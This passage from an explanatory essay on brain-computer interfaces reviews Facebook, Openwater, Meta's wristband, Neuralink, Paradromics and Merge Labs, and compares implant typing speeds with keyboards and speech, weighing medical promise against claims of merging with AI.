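Facebook's target was 100 words a minute. MIT Technology Review reported that Dugan had promised a skullcap that could do this within two years, and called the announcement a "surreal attempt to grab attention". Facebook's researchers hoped to find a faster optical signal from the neurons themselves. The company also paid for experiments at the University of California, San Francisco, where surgeons placed electrodes on the surface of the brain. In July 2021 the university's team reported that a man who had lost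 his speech after a stroke could produce about 15 words a minute, from a vocabulary of 50, with roughly a quarter of the words wrong. The result was medically important, but even with electrodes directly on the brain, the speed was less than a sixth of what Facebook wanted from a device outside the head. The company ended its headset project that month.

Openwater made the largest claims. Its founder, Mary Lou Jepsen, who had worked on displays at Google and Facebook, proposed lining a hat with infrared light sources and detectors, and using holography to correct for the way tissue scatters light. She said the hat would produce images as detailed as a hospital scanner's and would eventually read thoughts. She predicted telepathy within eight years, a period that ended in 2025. Openwater (2026) now describes itself as an open-source medical technology company. One of its devices, which has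 little to do with Jepsen's original claim, sends focused ultrasound into the body to alter nerve activity. Researchers in North Carolina plan to test it on patients with tremor or an inflamed spinal cord.

### From the brain to the wrist

Facebook's work in this period did lead to a product, which measures electrical activity in muscles. CTRL-labs, founded by the software engineer and neuroscientist Thomas Reardon with other neuroscientists from Columbia University, had developed a band that detects this activity in the forearm. Muscle activity is much easier to record than brain activity because one nerve cell from the spinal cord can make hundreds of muscle fibres fire together, and their combined signal reaches the skin without crossing bone.

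Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, published its main results on the wristband in *Nature* in July 2025. It had trained its decoders on recordings from thousands of people, so the band worked for new users without calibration. Wearers who moved their fingers as if holding a pen wrote 20.9 words a minute on average. Meta began selling the band with display glasses that September.

The wristband depends on muscles, as the Boston Arm did, so it is not a BCI. It shows how a company that wanted a mass-market device could avoid the skull, provided that its customers could at least tense the right muscles.

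### Threads and electrodes

Neuralink chose surgery from the beginning. Stiff electrodes damage the soft tissue around them, but flexible ones bend when a surgeon tries to push them in. Neuralink's 2019 design used polymer threads thinner than a hair, each with a small loop at the end. A robot hooked the loop with a needle, pushed the thread into the brain while avoiding blood vessels, and withdrew the needle.

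The largest version of Neuralink's 2019 system had 96 threads with 32 electrodes each, or 3,072 electrodes. The robot could insert up to six threads a minute, so a full set would take at least 16 minutes. Neuralink tested the system in rats and read out the data through a cable. For human use, the company accepted fewer electrodes in exchange for a wireless implant. Fortune (2024) describes a device about the size of a quarter with over 1,000 electrodes, about a third of the 2019 maximum.

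Paradromics, founded by the neuroscientist Matt Angle, uses stiffer metal electrodes, and speech is its first medical target. Its *Clinical Study* reports that the implant transmitted more than 200 bits a second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, or more than 100 bits a second with a delay of 11 milliseconds. Both rates are far above any reported for people with implants. But the company measured them in sheep, by playing sounds and using the animals' brain activity to identify which sound they had heard. A person trying to speak has to produce the signal, and nobody yet knows how much of the implant's capacity will be useful for that.

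### Patients first, symbiosis later

From the start, Neuralink has described its purpose as both treating patients and protecting humanity from AI. In a 2017 interview with the website Wait But Why, Musk promised a product for certain severe brain injuries, such as those caused by strokes, in about four years (Toh, 2017, *Elon Musk Outlines His Mission to Link Human Brains With Computers*). He thought people without disabilities might use the technology in eight to ten years. According to another report of the interview, reproduced in Slashdot's *Inside Elon Musk's New Company Neuralink Which Aims To Fight Brain Conditions*, the electrodes would first treat patients and later "help humanity avoid subjugation at the hands of intelligent machines".

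Neuralink has put medical treatment first for some audiences and merging with AI first for others. The company's 2019 technical paper opens with "the restoration of sensory and motor function". At the launch event for the same design, Musk told the public that people could eventually achieve "a sort of symbiosis with artificial intelligence". In November 2026 Neuralink announced permission for a trial of its implant and added that "Those with ALS may be eligible", referring to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which gradually paralyses the body. Six months earlier its president had spoken at an event run by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, and Neuralink lists the talk as being about how to build "the bridge between the human brain and AI". In *Neuralink*, a page about the investment, Sequoia gives both purposes: "restore autonomy to those with unmet medical needs today and unlock human potential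 tomorrow".

Restoring lost functions and adding new ones are compatible aims. Sumner Norman, a co-founder of the newer company Merge Labs, argues that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum", because the technology that restores a lost function may later create a new one. Medical trials are also the only acceptable way to learn whether an implant is safe. But success with patients provides little evidence about augmentation. Regulators judge a device by its intended use. They can reasonably accept the risk of brain surgery if an implant lets a paralysed woman write to her family, and they do not have to ask whether it would help someone who can type.

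Press coverage sometimes leaves out the computer interface between a brain implant and an AI. In a LIFE profile of Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, Ashlee Vance writes that other people talk to AI through chat windows, while Arbaugh would have it fused into his brain. Arbaugh's implant reads signals from his motor cortex, and software turns them into cursor movements. He can use the cursor to open the same kind of chat window that other people use.

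The medical promise has critics too. Fortune quotes the neuroscientist James Wu, who objected that the company was paying only for implants that the average disabled patient would realistically never use unless health care systems changed. A trial cannot test this objection, because the company or its backers pay for the participants' surgery and support.

### Neuralink in late 2026

Surgeons implanted Neuralink's device in Arbaugh in January 2024, less than two years after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first refused to allow human trials. Some of the threads later slipped out of his brain. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026) relays the company's claims that the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants after changes to the procedure, and that the device has caused no serious harm. Newsmax's *Musk* (2025) reports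 that Musk promised high-volume production and fully automated surgery for 2026. The company had 21 participants in January, and Dent's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports more than 30 in late November, which is steady growth but not high volume. In June its robot pushed threads straight through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, for the first time in a trial, which may simplify the surgery. The FDA has allowed a pivotal trial, the kind meant to supply the main evidence for approval. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* points out that the FDA has not approved the implant itself, which remains experimental.

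### Merge Labs

Sam Altman's company Merge Labs launched publicly on 15 January 2026 with $252 million from investors. OpenAI was the largest investor, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*. Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded Merge in a personal capacity and sits on its board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites an earlier report that he would not invest his own money, though some later accounts list him among the backers.

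OpenAI wrote in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that technology becomes more useful whenever people gain a more direct way to express their intent. It expects brain-computer interfaces to offer "a natural, human-centered way for anyone to seamlessly interact with AI". It will work with Merge on scientific AI models, and it expects an AI "operating system" to interpret the user's intent from limited and noisy signals. Such a system will have to guess more when the signal is weaker, and users will find it harder to tell whether a command was really theirs.

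OpenAI's reasons are about convenience and don't mention the conflict between species that Altman had proposed merging to avoid. OpenAI also has a commercial interest, since it sells the kind of AI that people would use through the device. Alex Blania, another co-founder, gave a reason closer to Musk's worry about what purpose people will have. In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, he says that a device to help people use very capable AI is as important as the AI itself, because it "makes this technology meaningful to us".

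Merge wants to replace electrodes with ultrasound and molecules. An ultrasound device sends high-frequency sound into the brain and detects the echoes from moving red blood cells. It can use these echoes to calculate where blood flow has changed, and therefore where neurons have been active. The sound travels centimetres into the brain, whereas most electrodes pick up only nearby cells, and the device can show details about a tenth of a millimetre across. But the signal still depends on blood flow, so it has the delay of one to two seconds that Zhang describes.

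Merge hopes to put proteins into neurons that would change how a cell reflects ultrasound when it is active, so that the device could detect the activity without relying on the slower change in blood flow. Mikhail Shapiro, a co-founder from the California Institute of Technology, has spent years developing proteins that show up on ultrasound. The company will not say how it would get the proteins into a human brain. Core Memory expects it to use gene therapy, but says that no existing gene therapy could spread widely enough and that a dose for one adult could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

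Merge says its technology will "avoid implants into brain tissue", but that does not rule out surgery. The skull weakens and distorts ultrasound, so the first device might have to sit under the bone, on the dura. Gene therapy would also change the neurons themselves, perhaps permanently. DARPA wanted soldiers to be able to take off a headset at night, but a user could not remove the proteins that gene therapy adds to neurons.

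The ultrasound work comes from Forest Neurotech, a non-profit that Norman, Tyson Aflalo and Will Biederman founded in 2023. It built a small ultrasound device for imaging the brain and, with hospitals in Los Angeles, detected activity related to hearing in people with brain injuries. Norman and Aflalo later helped found Merge. Biederman started a rival, Bridge Neurotech, which announced $13.5 million in funding in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that Bridge plans a wearable device that needs no surgery, and is recruiting healthy adults for its first study. It will also accept people who have had part of the skull replaced with certain artificial materials, probably because these let more sound through.

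Merge has not yet announced a prototype. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) notes that the company has not said which medical or commercial uses it plans. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) quotes the company as thinking "in decades rather than years". That timescale is realistic for the science but fits poorly with Altman's view that superhuman AI is close.

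### Compared with a keyboard or a voice

No device yet connects a healthy person to an AI better than a keyboard or voice does, at least if better means faster. Implants come closest in moving a cursor. In the usual test, the user clicks on whichever square of a grid lights up, and the score is:

bits per second = log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds

Here *N* is the number of squares. On a grid of 900, each correct click is worth about 9.8 bits, so a score of 10 means roughly one correct click a second. Neuralink says that people without disabilities score 8 to 10 with a mouse, and in October 2026 it reported a record of 11.32 with its implant. This is a remarkable result for people who cannot move their hands, but 11.32 is the best score with an implant, while the mouse scores are averages. All the figures come from Neuralink, and they measure only choices among squares.

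Words are a more useful test for talking to an AI:

| Method | Words a minute |
|---|---|
| Typing with imagined finger movements, independent study | 22 |
| The same, Neuralink's best participants | 40 |
| Meta's wristband | 21 |
| Phone keyboard, typical user | 36 |
| Computer keyboard, typical user | 50 |
| Ordinary speech | 150 |

The first figure comes from *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), a study of two people. One of them reached that speed with 1.6 per cent of words wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Speech implants are faster, and reached up to 78 words a minute in 2023. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives Neuralink's goal for speech as 140 words a minute, which would roughly match the speed of ordinary talking.

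That would be an enormous gain for someone who has lost their voice, and part of it is already possible. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man who has used a speech implant independently for two years and can work full time.

The most direct link to an AI so far is also for a patient. In October 2026 Neuralink's engineers spent 72 hours improving the implant software used by a man who can no longer speak. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* reports that he can now imagine saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an agent based on Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, carries it out on his computer. A person who can speak could give the same command aloud. The implant also carries signals only from the man to the agent, and he sees or hears the results as any other user would.

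Meta's wristband is slower than a phone keyboard, but its wearer can answer a message silently during a meeting without taking out a phone. Of the projects that began between 2015 and 2017, only this one has given healthy people a new way to control a computer.

A faster link may also matter less as AI improves. Giving an AI agent a 20-word instruction takes 24 seconds at a keyboard and 8 seconds by voice. If the agent then works alone for three hours, even an instantaneous brain link would save almost no time. It would save more in work that needs constant correction, such as adjusting the shape of a design on a screen.
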